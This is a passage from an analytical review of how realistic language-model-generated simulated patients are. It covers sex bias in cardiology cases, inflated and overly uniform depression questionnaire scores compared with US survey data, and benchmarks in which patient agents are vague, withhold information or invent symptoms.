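In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), Krieger, Hameed and colleagues applied the audit method of Zack and colleagues to 15 heart and blood vessel conditions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each wrote 15,000 cases.

GPT-4 overrepresented men among patients with 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about half of real ones, and 88% of its patients with high blood pressure, compared with about 49% in reality.

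GPT-4o improved only partly. It overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. Heart attacks were among its worst results, as 93% of the patients it wrote were men, compared with about 61% of real patients. The researchers picked conditions in which they expected to find bias, so the averages may not hold for cardiology as a whole.

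Simulating too many men would make heart attacks without chest pain slightly too rare, even if the symptoms were realistic for each sex. At the registry's rates for men and women, 31.5% of heart attacks would occur without chest pain if 93% of patients were male, compared with 35.1% if 61% were male. The effect on the number of women without chest pain would be larger, with a drop from about 164 to about 30 per 1,000 heart attacks.

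### The same notes with the sex changed

Krieger and colleagues also tested diagnosis. They took the notes of 50 consecutive heart and vascular patients from the Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV and made two versions of each, identical except for the patient's sex. For each version, GPT-4o listed the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times.

The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the sexes for 11 of the 50 notes. It was worse for the female version in eight and better in three. The table gives some of the average ranks, where 1 is the top of the list:

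| Correct diagnosis | Patient described as a woman | Patient described as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) | 9.11 | 6.23 |
| Atrial flutter (a rapid heart rhythm) | 10.61 | 8.88 |
| Carotid artery disease | 5.66 | 4.14 |
| Heart attack, with ST elevation on the heart tracing | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Heart attack, without ST elevation | 10.91 | 10.47 |
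| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), first of two notes | 1.42 | 1.98 |

The list had only ten places, so an average rank near 11 presumably means that GPT-4o nearly always missed the heart attack without ST elevation, whichever sex the note gave. In four of the 11 notes, it also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman than for the man. For a patient with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), anxiety had an average rank of 6.5 on the woman's list and 8.1 on the man's.

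These results are good evidence that the patient's sex alone can change GPT-4o's ranking. They are weaker evidence of a general bias against women, because if each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. Some change in rank may also be justified. Aortic aneurysms are more common in men and anxiety disorders in women, so a good doctor might order the two lists differently. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o adjusted too much. Krieger and colleagues treat the findings as a source of hypotheses.

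### When a common symptom becomes universal

Krieger and colleagues counted their simulated patients by sex but not by symptom, so their study can't show how many of the heart attacks involved chest pain. The closest evidence about symptoms comes from psychiatry. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in symptom questionnaires while playing patients, and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score.

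At the higher scores on a depression questionnaire, at least 99% of the models' responses included all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% to 62% of real people with the same scores. But the simulated patients reported unusual symptoms less often than real people did. On a scale of physical symptoms, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real respondents.

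The researchers attribute this to the model giving each symptom at the level typical of the named disease. Symptoms that most real patients have then appear in nearly all simulated patients, and less typical symptoms disappear. If models treat heart attacks the same way, almost all simulated patients would have chest pain, compared with about two thirds of real ones. This is a plausible extrapolation from depression questionnaires, but they are quite different from emergency cases.

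### What an agent would learn about a patient without pain

Suppose, then, that 95% of simulated heart attacks cause chest pain, compared with 67% of real ones. The 67% comes from the 2000 registry study and the 95% is an assumption. Assume also that 10% of the patients an agent sees are having a heart attack, and that 80% of comparable patients without one have no chest pain. By Bayes' rule, the risk for a patient without pain is:

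P(attack | no pain) = P(no pain | attack) × P(attack) / P(no pain)

In the simulation this is 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.725, or about 0.7%. With the registry's figure it is 0.33 × 0.10 / 0.753, or about 4.4%. The difference is easier to see in counts:

| Among 1,000 patients | Simulation | Registry figure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without chest pain | 5 | 33 |
| Other patients without chest pain | 720 | 720 |
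| Risk without chest pain | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Risk with chest pain | 35% | 27% |

An agent that learned from the simulated patients would underestimate the risk of a heart attack in patients without chest pain by a factor of more than six, and somewhat overestimate it in patients with pain. If it ordered an electrocardiogram only for patients whose estimated risk was above 2% (also an assumed figure), it would skip everyone without pain. It would then miss 33 of every 100 heart attacks in the hospital, but only five of every 100 in the simulation, so its score there would still look good.

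This is a presentation shift, since the disease looks different in the two places, whereas in a prevalence shift only its frequency changes. Correcting the prevalence doesn't repair it. The simulation above already has the right prevalence, 10%, and still gives the wrong risk. Bayes' rule in odds form shows why:

odds after seeing no pain = odds before × P(no pain | attack) / P(no pain | no attack)

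The likelihood ratio for a heart attack in a patient without chest pain is 0.06 in the simulation and 0.41 with the registry's figure. The simulated odds of a heart attack in these patients are therefore too low by a factor of 6.6 at any prevalence. A designer could raise their risk to 4.4% by giving about 42% of all patients heart attacks, but that is far too many, and the risk with chest pain would then be 78% instead of 27%.

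The size of the error depends heavily on the registry. The 11.0% that the Brazilian cardiologists recorded would imply a true risk without pain of about 1.5%. With the overall Brazilian figure of 4.8%, the assumed simulation would be almost exactly right.

### How models handle unusual cases

Standard tests reveal little about this weakness. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* notes that current evaluations of these programs don't specifically include atypical presentations.

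*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) was an early and encouraging exception. It used 3,562 published case reports of rare diseases, unusual presentations of common ones and unexpected responses to treatment. GPT-4o chose the right diagnosis from a list 87.9% of the time. However, it kept 87% of that accuracy when it saw only the first fifth of each case, which suggests the list made the task fairly easy. The reports were also public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of them.

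In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test. They started with *DDXPlus* (2022), a large set of synthetic patients covering 49 diseases, and chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model turned each case into a first-person story, then replaced only the few findings that pointed to the correct disease with findings that pointed to its rival. The altered patient has the rival disease but still mostly looks like someone with the original one.

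GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the 5,383 original cases correctly. When it got the original right, it repeated that diagnosis for the altered version 52% of the time, although the correct answer had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this error 43% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61%. Pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can resemble flu or anxiety, were among the diseases with the most such errors.

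Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96% valid, so invalid pairs are unlikely to explain the result. But the test can't measure the error rate for ordinary patients, because cases where two diseases are almost equally likely are harder than most atypical cases in a clinic. Much stronger models have also since replaced the three tested.

Practice helped somewhat. The team built an agent on the open model Qwen3-32B that checks the evidence for and against each diagnosis and stores what it learns from training cases. Its rate of repeating the old diagnosis fell from 43% to 34%, and the share of pairs in which it got both versions right doubled to 24%. The training and test cases came from the same synthetic data, so the gain may be smaller on other cases.

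### Writing atypical patients on purpose

Some recent generators use prompts that explicitly request atypical cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses a language model to write test cases in sets of two to four. For diagnosis, the prompt lists three kinds: a patient who seems to have one disease but has another, a patient who doesn't seem to have the disease but does, and a borderline case. The model chooses the unusual features, but they must come from a reference text on the disease. If it writes one case of each kind, a third of the cases will have an atypical presentation. That happens to match the American figure for painless heart attacks, but the share would be the same for any other disease.

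*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulator that gives each training patient a typical, atypical, somatic (mainly physical complaints), subclinical (too mild for a diagnosis) or mixed presentation. The trained agent beat its untrained version in 77% of matched comparisons in which psychiatrists played the patients. This is encouraging for the training as a whole, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the atypical cases.

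*CaseWeaver* (Qu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises clinical guidelines for a disease, then uses a random seed to vary the presentation, severity, risk factors and other illnesses within what the guidelines allow. Its 20 heart attack cases scored 0.547 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.210 for cases from a directly prompted model. But a varied set could still have chest pain in every case, and the published example, a 68-year-old woman, has it.

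*CaseWeaver*'s other measure may even discourage painless cases. It is the share of cases that a doctor agent in *AgentClinic* diagnoses correctly, which was 93%, and a higher share is treated as better. Real doctors recognised painless heart attacks at admission less than half as often as painful ones, so adding a realistic number of them would probably lower the score.

A more direct method is to decide the symptoms before the language model writes the record, as *Patient-Zero* does for age and sex. In *The Average Patient*, models that were given a real person's symptom profile and only had to put it into words recovered half to two thirds of the real variation in interviews. For heart attacks, a program could decide at random whether the patient has chest pain, using registry rates for the patient's age, sex and other illnesses. Any later quality check would have to accept a heart attack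 without chest pain as plausible.

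## Simulated depression scores compared with a national survey

The heart attack calculation relied on an assumed rate of chest pain in simulated patients. Depression is easier to check because doctors measure it with short questionnaires, tens of thousands of adults have answered the same questions in a US government survey, and a language model can answer them as many times as a researcher likes. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Patrick Keough, uses this approach and is probably the most direct test so far of population-level realism.

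### The scale and the design

The questionnaire is the PHQ-8, which asks how often eight symptoms, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, have bothered a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 24. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and 20 or more as severe. A total of 10 is the usual cutoff between watchful waiting and treatment.

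Keough combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 demographic groups, each with one fixed description that mentioned no symptoms. Four low-cost models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7) each answered 60 times per group, for a total of 28,800 responses. Half the prompts listed the patient's details as a clinician would enter them, and the other half were written as first-person self-descriptions. All the prompts asked for answers that were statistically likely for that group in the US population.

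The comparison figures came from NHANES, a national health survey, and were weighted to represent US adults. NHANES doesn't record gender identity, so Keough compared it only with the 14,400 responses for cisgender patients, those whose gender matches their sex at birth.

### Plausible patients

Keough checked individual cases against a rule from DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which requires low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression. A patient with a total of 10 or more had to score at least 2 on one of those two symptoms. For example, a patient who scored 1 on both and 2 on five others, for a total of 12, would break the rule.

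Of the 9,590 simulated patients with a total of 10 or more, only 257 (2.68%) broke this rule. The rule is fairly lenient, so Keough also calculated how many would break it by chance. If each patient's total were held fixed and the eight answers were drawn separately, at the rates typical of that model and group, 10.4% would break it. Three of the models therefore seem to have learned that these two symptoms are central to depression. GLM-4.7 did no better than chance, with 6.24% of its cases breaking the rule compared with an expected 6.12%.

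This is good evidence that the cases are coherent in one respect. It isn't a full clinical review, since no clinician read them.

### An impossible population

As a population, the same patients look nothing like American adults:

| Measure | Simulated patients | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-8 total | 6.99 | 2.98 |
| Total of 10 or more | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Total of 20 or more (severe) | 0 of 14,400 | about 1 in 170 |
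| Average for Black patients minus average for White patients | −0.13 | +0.33 |

The 18.2% presumably covers only cisgender patients, like the other figures, because a third of all 28,800 responses reached 10.

Simulated depression scores were too high in every group that Keough could compare with the survey, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. The error was largest for people on low incomes, partly because the simulated and real groups didn't match. The simulated patients were described as both poor and on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans, and real people with both characteristics score higher than poor people in general. Compared with real people who were both poor and on Medicaid, the simulated patients scored 4.2 points too high.

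Although too many simulated patients were depressed, none of the 14,400 cisgender ones were severely depressed, compared with about 85 expected at the real rate. All 16 severe cases in the full set were transgender patients, and GLM-4.7 generated 14 of them. This is worse for a doctor agent than a wrong prevalence, because rebalancing the set can't add severely depressed cisgender patients if it contains none.

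The simulated groups also failed to reproduce two racial gaps in the survey, where Black and Hispanic adults score slightly higher on average than White adults. Yet the same kind of model exaggerates racial differences when it chooses who has a disease. The real gap between Black and White adults is only a third of a point, too small to matter when treating one patient. It matters more to someone using simulated patients to study health disparities, who would wrongly conclude that there was no disparity.

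The simulated patients' depression and anxiety were also too closely linked. Their scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.79, while a study of real primary care patients found correlations of 0.64 to 0.75 among depression, anxiety and physical symptoms. Synthea has a more severe version of this problem with diabetes and high blood pressure.

### The same prompt twice

When Keough ran the same prompt twice, about a third of the simulated patients changed severity category, and one in five crossed the treatment threshold. No model was best on every measure:

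| Model | Average excess in PHQ-8 total | Repeat runs that changed category | High-scoring cases that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 2.68 | 41% | 6.24% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3.27 | 30% | 0.55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.82 | 25% | 0.35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.93 | 39% | 3.32% |

These changes are a fault if the responses represent one patient's test result, because a patient who needs treatment in one run and not in the next is useless for testing a doctor agent. But if each response represents a different member of the group, the responses should vary. Among the roughly 21,000 NHANES respondents from 2013 to 2023 whose scores appear in *The Average Patient*, 73% had a total below 5, 18% were in the mild range and 10% scored 10 or more. Two respondents picked at random would fall into different categories about 44% of the time. As a sample of a population, then, the simulated patients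 don't change category too often, but the distribution of their scores doesn't match the survey's.

In a follow-up with 12 of the groups, setting the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of their randomness, reduced changes of category from 32% to 13%, but mostly by making some models repeat the same results. Gemini-3-Flash gave the same total all 30 times for three quarters of its groups, while the setting made little difference to GLM-4.7. Some of the groups had been close to the treatment threshold, with responses on both sides of it. At temperature zero, their responses usually fell on one side, so the results no longer showed that these cases were borderline.

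### Why subtracting points doesn't repair it

Subtracting four points from every simulated patient's score would correct an average overestimate of four points, but it would leave low-income patients about 1.5 points too high and the group with the smallest error about 1.2 points too low. It would also move the highest scores further below the severe range, which already contains no simulated patients.

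A separate correction for each race, gender and income level would do better. It would still leave errors of about 0.4 points for particular combinations of these characteristics, because the errors for the separate characteristics don't simply add up. That is only about a quarter of the random variation between repeat runs, so a designer could correct most of the error in the averages this way. The designer would have to measure the corrections again for each model, because the effect of each characteristic on the score varied considerably between models.

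The links between symptoms are harder to repair. In one group, patients who sleep badly may usually be tired as well, while in another the two symptoms may be almost unrelated. Keough calculated the correlation between every pair of symptoms in each group and measured how far apart two groups were:

distance = √ Σ (correlation in group A − correlation in group B)²

The comparison used patients with similar total scores, so that differences in severity wouldn't distort it. The distance between low-income and high-income patients was 0.80. When Keough shuffled the group labels at random, that distance stayed below 0.19 in 95% of cases. The distance between Black and White patients was much smaller, at 0.21, but still above the corresponding limit of 0.14 from shuffling. All 14 pairs of groups differed by more than chance would explain.

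Subtracting points can't change any of this, because a correlation stays the same when a constant is taken from either score:

corr(sleep − a, tiredness − b) = corr(sleep, tiredness)

A designer would have to change which symptoms each patient has, and would need real data on how the symptoms combine to do that correctly.

These distances compare simulated groups with one another, and real groups may differ too. A separate analysis used the survey data, where a single factor, roughly how depressed a person is, accounts well for the correlations between symptoms, with a typical error of 0.04. In the simulated groups, the error was between 0.09 and 0.13. Some of this error came from pooling four models that behave differently. When Keough analysed each model separately, most groups from Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 had errors within the usual cutoff of 0.08.

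### What the audit can't show

All the responses for a group came from one fixed description, so they are more like one person answering repeatedly than many different people, and their spread can't fairly be compared with the spread in a real population. An earlier version of the paper made that comparison and reported that simulated income groups had only about half the real variation, but Keough has since withdrawn the result. Measuring variation properly would require asking the models for many distinct individuals in each group.

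The same limitation makes the missing severe cases harder to interpret. A description of a married man with a high income gives a model no reason to make him severely depressed, even if a few such men are. Keough also notes that severe cases could be missing because the model generally tends to choose middling answers on numbered scales. Still, designers who generate patients from demographic descriptions alone should expect the same shortage of severe cases.

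Another objection is that NHANES interviewers read the questions aloud, while the models filled in a written form, and people may admit to more symptoms on paper. Keough accepts that the audit can't separate this effect from error by the models. Patients who complete a depression questionnaire at a clinic also tend to score higher than the general public. Keough estimates an average of 4.6 to 5.6 for primary care patients, which would reduce the excess from 4.0 points to between 1.4 and 2.4. In one US internet panel, the average was about 6.4, or 0.6 points below the simulated patients.

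Keough replies that volunteers for internet panels tend to report more depression than the public, and that the answers from two of the models cluster more tightly than those of any human sample. The second reply is weak because the design makes clustering likely. A better reply is that the prompts asked for answers typical of the US population, so the national survey is the right comparison. The models' scores are probably too high, but the published range for the excess, 2.8 to 5.5, understates the uncertainty.

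The timing of the simulations and the survey is a smaller concern. Keough ran the clinician-style prompts in late December 2025 and the first-person ones about twelve days later, so the 0.32-point difference between them could come from a change in the models. Keough considers this unlikely because the difference ranged from zero for GPT-4o-mini to 0.74 points for DeepSeek-V3, in no pattern that updates would explain. Both kinds of prompt also gave scores far above the survey's. When Keough repeated 12 of the groups eight months later, their averages had moved by only 0.23 points. The age of the survey data isn't a good explanation for the higher simulated scores either, since 10% of NHANES respondents from 2013 to 2023 reached the treatment threshold, which is still well below 18.2%.

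No national figures exist for the transgender patients, who make up half of those simulated. The models gave transgender women an average depression score of 10.1, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women, and transgender men 9.9, compared with 6.6 for cisgender men. Another federal survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but no released file contains both sets of answers. The difference between transgender and cisgender patients ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash, so at least some of the models must be far off.

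### The same total, different symptoms

Keough's comparisons with real people mostly use total scores, but people with the same total can have very different symptoms. *The Average Patient*, from November 2026, therefore compares simulated and real people's individual answers when their totals are equal. It tested 17 models from eight companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keough tested only one of the 17, GPT-4o-mini. The prompts named a condition and usually its severity, such as "moderately severe depression". Each model completed each questionnaire 450 times.

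The main depression questionnaire was the PHQ-9, which adds a question about thoughts of death or self-harm to the PHQ-8 and is scored from 0 to 27. To measure variety, the researchers took two respondents with the same total score and added up the differences between their answers to each question. For example, if one person answers 2 to all nine questions and another answers 3 to six of them and 0 to the rest, both score 18. Their answers differ by one point on six questions and by two points on three, for a total difference of 12.

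For real people with totals from 15 to 24, the average difference was 7.35. For the models it was between 0.83 and 2.43, or 3.0 to 8.6 times smaller. Across all the questionnaires, the models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people wherever there was enough data for an estimate. The models also rarely left a symptom out, answering "not at all" to at most 4.5% of the questions at these PHQ-9 totals, compared with 10% to 15% for real respondents.

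The simulated patients also varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than one sample of real patients, 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a trial of depression care. This comparison may be fairer than the one with the national survey, because most survey respondents aren't psychiatric patients. The patients in this sample were also less likely than NHANES respondents with the same total scores to have all nine symptoms (2.5% compared with 5.0%). Real patients therefore seem no closer to the textbook description of depression than other people with the same scores.

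Even people who are faking leave out symptoms more realistically than the models do. In an earlier experiment, 39 healthy students pretended to have been injured to get a discount on their tuition. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress, they answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. Although the human groups were small, the gap is large.

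*The Average Patient* agrees with Keough that simulated patients score too high:

| Severity in the prompt | Range for that severity | Median total from the models |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The wording "mild depression" doesn't seem to fully explain the high scores. A model might reasonably interpret it as a diagnosed illness, which usually implies a total of at least 10. But when the prompt described only a mild effect on daily life, without naming a severity, the two models tested still produced scores above the mild range at least 94% of the time.

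The last row helps explain why Keough's audit found almost no severe cases. Language models readily produce severely depressed patients when prompted to, but none of the prompts in the audit specified severe depression. A designer who wants one patient in 170 to be severely depressed should therefore use code to choose which patients those are.

The two studies also agree that the links between symptoms are wrong. Among real people with the same total, those who sleep badly are somewhat more likely to be tired. This link was weaker in all 17 models, and in the typical model it had disappeared. But *The Average Patient* can support a conclusion that Keough had to withdraw, that simulated patients vary too little, because it compares them only with people who have the same total. Its basic prompts also give the model little to vary, so the researchers tried adding information. The table shows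 the median result for seven models, as a percentage of the variety among real people with the same totals:

| What the model received | Share of real variety |
|---|---|
| A severity only | 16% |
| A severity and a short biography | 23% |
| A severity and a reminder that patients differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| Client intake forms from a published simulator | 39% |
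| Detailed patient profiles from another simulator | 41% |
| Five real people's completed questionnaires | 48% |

Biographies helped little because they contained nothing about symptoms. Larger models didn't reliably give more varied answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on the measure of variety, compared with 2.32 for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest version. Letting models reason before answering changed the results somewhat, but none of the 52 combinations of model and settings exceeded 57% of the variety among real respondents.

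The lack of variety also weakens tests of doctor agents. The researchers asked simulated patients a fixed list of questions about symptoms, and a language model rated each symptom from the answers. When the patients had real people's symptom profiles, they lacked on average 18.8% of the eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. The model judged correctly whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time, while an assessor that reported every symptom regardless of the answers would have been right 81% of the time. Patients who had been told only how severe their depression was lacked at most 0.3% of the symptoms, so the two assessors would have scored practically the same.

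## Vague, incomplete and contradictory histories

A simulated patient's record can contain realistic symptoms, but the patient may describe them unrealistically well. A real patient asked what medicines he takes may not know the name of his heart tablet. He may forget the antibiotic he finished two weeks ago, or leave out his sleeping pills because he is embarrassed. Or he may say he takes his tablets every day when he stopped last month.

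The doctor has to handle each of these problems differently. A pharmacy can supply a drug name the patient never knew, a question can help him remember what he forgot, and reassurance can help him talk about the sleeping pills. The false answer is harder to detect because it sounds like a true one, and the doctor may need a blood test.

It isn't always clear whether a patient has forgotten something or never knew it. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) supports its account of poor memory with a finding that patients reported only 17.4% of the strokes visible on brain scans. But small strokes often cause no noticeable symptoms, so many of these patients probably never knew about them.

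### Why patient agents answer too well

A patient agent usually has the whole record in its instructions. In the default version of *ProMed* (2025), a method for training doctor agents to ask better questions, the patient agent answers directly from the complete set of facts, so it can give the exact day the pain began if that is in the record. Patient agents also tend to volunteer information nobody asked for, which *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists among the most common problems with simulated patients, along with too little variety in their behaviour.

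*AgentClinic* included an early attempt at more difficult patients. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote instructions for patients with various biases, such as one who has already diagnosed himself or one who distrusts the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation. The effects were small. With GPT-4, cognitive biases in the patient lowered diagnostic accuracy from 52% to 48%, and prejudice against the doctor lowered it to 51%. GPT-4 openly refused the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues about gender bias.

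Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as an unbiased patient lowered the doctor agent's accuracy from 52% to 48%. Schmidgall and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 patients gave more detailed answers. A doctor agent's score therefore depends partly on how forthcoming the patient agent is.

### Personas, and patients who still say too much

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives each patient agent a persona as well as a record. The 170 records come from the Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV and its emergency department counterpart, and cover heart attack, stroke, pneumonia, urinary infection and blocked intestine. A persona combines one of six personalities (neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive or verbose), one of three levels of language skill, and good or poor recall of medical history. These 36 combinations and one highly confused persona make 37 in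 total.

Four clinicians held 108 conversations with these patients and rated them 3.89 out of 4 on average. They had a description of each persona, and most of the rating questions were about whether the patient matched it. The score is good evidence that the model can play an assigned part, but weaker evidence that real patients talk this way.

Poor recall in PatientSim affects the medical history, so a forgetful patient can still describe today's pain precisely. Won, Kook and Jo (2026) found in *Think Like a Doctor* that PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis, whereas real patients often don't. They instructed the patients to be less specific about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it started, how long it lasts, and what makes it better or worse. Talkative patients could hide the missing details in long, irrelevant answers.

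Three physicians then compared the old and new versions in 41 dialogues, without knowing which was which. They preferred the vaguer answer in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. This is modest support for the revision. If the percentages represent 19 and 10 dialogues, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time, and the physicians agreed with one another little more than would be expected by chance. The test was also hard for the new version, because it supplied only the last answer in each dialogue and the original simulator supplied the earlier ones.

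The physicians said vagueness made the answers feel authentic. Two physicians who reviewed ten full dialogues also found the vagueness plausible, but noticed that patients sometimes revealed an important symptom abruptly near the end or suggested diagnoses themselves.

### VeriSim: noise with a fact-checker

A model told to play a forgetful patient may invent details. Asked about chest pain, it might add a leg pain that isn't in the record, which would change the case the doctor agent has to diagnose. VeriSim is designed to make patients harder to understand without changing what is wrong with them.

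It has six kinds of communication "noise": poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety, rambling, reluctance to discuss stigmatised subjects, and a fixed belief about the diagnosis. Each has five levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). In the main experiment, every noisy patient had two kinds of noise, each at a level from 1 to 3.

The patient agent doesn't see the diagnosis. It drafts an answer, and a checking model splits the draft into separate medical claims. For each claim, the program retrieves the five closest entries from a database of medical terms in which the patient's own symptoms, illnesses and drugs are marked. The checking model decides whether the record supports the claim. This check allows a patient on metoprolol to say "my blood pressure pill" but rejects any mention of a diabetes pill by a patient without diabetes. The patient agent can rewrite a rejected answer twice.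 If the second rewrite is also rejected, the program substitutes a reply with no medical content.

This reduced the rate of invented medical facts from 24.2% to 6.7%. Prompting a model to check the answers without the database reduced it only to 17.8%. In a separate test, the checker caught 71 of 79 invented claims and wrongly rejected five of 121 true ones.

The example below paraphrases a published one, in which the noisy patient has a poor memory and a limited medical vocabulary.

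| Doctor's question | Cooperative patient | Noisy patient |
|---|---|---|
| When did the pain begin? | On Tuesday, three days ago, just after I'd had breakfast. | Hard to say. A week ago, or it could be two. |
| What does it feel like? | A stabbing pain on the left that shoots down my arm. | Just bad. There's a sort of weight on my chest, and my arm's not right. |

The two patients don't express quite the same underlying facts, although Mansouri and colleagues say they do. Three days have become one or two weeks, and a stabbing pain has become a weight, which is more typical of a heart attack. VeriSim's checker is better at catching added symptoms than at detecting changes to real ones. It is also designed to allow false denials that suit the persona, such as when a patient first says he doesn't drink.

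The experiment used 300 cases, some from the synthetic dataset *DDXPlus* and some from real emergency visits, and seven open models as doctors. The table shows five of them:

| Doctor agent | Correct, cooperative patients | Correct, noisy patients | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 35% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 79.2% | 63.1% | 36% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 64.2% | 41.8% | 50% |
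| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, with the largest falls in small models. Extra medical training made little difference. Even if all the remaining inventions had led to a wrong diagnosis, they would account for less than half of the smallest fall. Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.7 points with one kind of noise, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three. All seven models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

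Mansouri and colleagues examined why diagnoses failed, though they don't rank the six kinds of noise by the damage they do. In 43.6% of failures, irrelevant or alarmed answers misled the doctor agent. For example, a patient with pneumonia who rambles about a family trip may lead it to look for a tropical infection. In another 38.2%, the agent didn't clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems". In the rest, it decided too early, often because the patient had withheld something. One young man with early HIV infection hinted at an embarrassing symptom, genital sores, and asked to change the subject. The doctor agent never returned to the hint and suspected glandular fever.

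Some of these failures would be good medical practice. In one extreme case, a 54-year-old woman with chest pain insists that she is having a heart attack. The doctor agent orders heart tests and adds that severe anxiety could also explain her symptoms. VeriSim counts this as wrong because her record lists "panic attack", but a human doctor would be right to order the same tests.

### MedDialBench: missing information and false information

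VeriSim's main experiment always combines two kinds of noise, so it can't show which behaviour does the most harm. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested behaviours separately. It used 85 cases from *AgentClinic*, five doctor agents and 17 kinds of patient, for 7,225 dialogues in total. The doctor agents were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The patient agent, Claude Opus 4.5, followed a script written for each case. Luo and colleagues chose it after it carried out all nine scripted behaviours in a trial. GPT-5.1 carried out only two and otherwise acted like a slightly reserved but cooperative patient, which would make any doctor agent look robust.

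With cooperative patients, the five doctor agents were right 78.8% of the time on average. The table gives the average change in percentage points for each behaviour, calculated from the published scores:

| Behaviour | Milder form | Severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | −3.1 (occasional contradictions) | −22.4 (invented symptoms) |
| Beliefs about health | −5.9 (partial understanding) | −10.3 (complete denial) |
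| Disclosure | −2.8 (reluctant) | −9.9 (withholding) |
| Attitude | −6.6 (impatient) | −8.2 (domineering) |
| Expression | +0.7 (vague) | +2.4 (incoherent) |

Inventing symptoms was by far the most damaging behaviour, and the only one with a statistically significant effect on all five models. It lowered their accuracy by 18.8 to 30.6 points. Gemini, which performed best with cooperative patients, had the largest drop.

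False information lowers accuracy more than missing information does, even when the doctor agent learns nearly as many true facts as usual. When patients invented symptoms, the share of true facts the agent learned fell by only six percentage points. When patients withheld information, that share fell by about eight points, but accuracy fell less than half as much as it did with invented symptoms. The agent can also recover withheld facts. One withholding patient is scripted to reveal them once the doctor asks directly, explains why the question matters and reassures him. Models that asked more questions recovered more of the missing facts, but invented symptoms misled them about as often as they misled other models.

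The two behaviours are worse in combination. If their effects were independent, the expected accuracy would be:

expected accuracy = 56.5% × 68.9% / 78.8% ≈ 49.4%

The first two numbers are the accuracies with patients who invent facts and patients who withhold them, and the third is the accuracy with cooperative patients. The actual figure was 40.2%. One patient had brief spells of vertigo caused by changes in head position. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only exaggerated or only withheld facts. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain. He had hidden the fact that the vertigo began when he moved his head, which would have exposed the false story.

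Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can't solve invented symptoms, and that doctor agents need to check what patients say against examinations, tests and records. This is probably right in general, but one of their cases is an exception. A patient with a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug invented a headache and a stiff neck, which suggested meningitis. Claude learned about the drug by asking a routine question about medicines, and made the right diagnosis.

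The 22.4-point fall is best read as a worst case. A language model with access to the diagnosis wrote the false symptoms, so it could make them point to a specific rival disease. Real patients who exaggerate seldom know enough medicine to mislead a doctor so efficiently. The doctor agents also had no examination findings or test results, which would have exposed some of the false symptoms.

### Adding realism step by step

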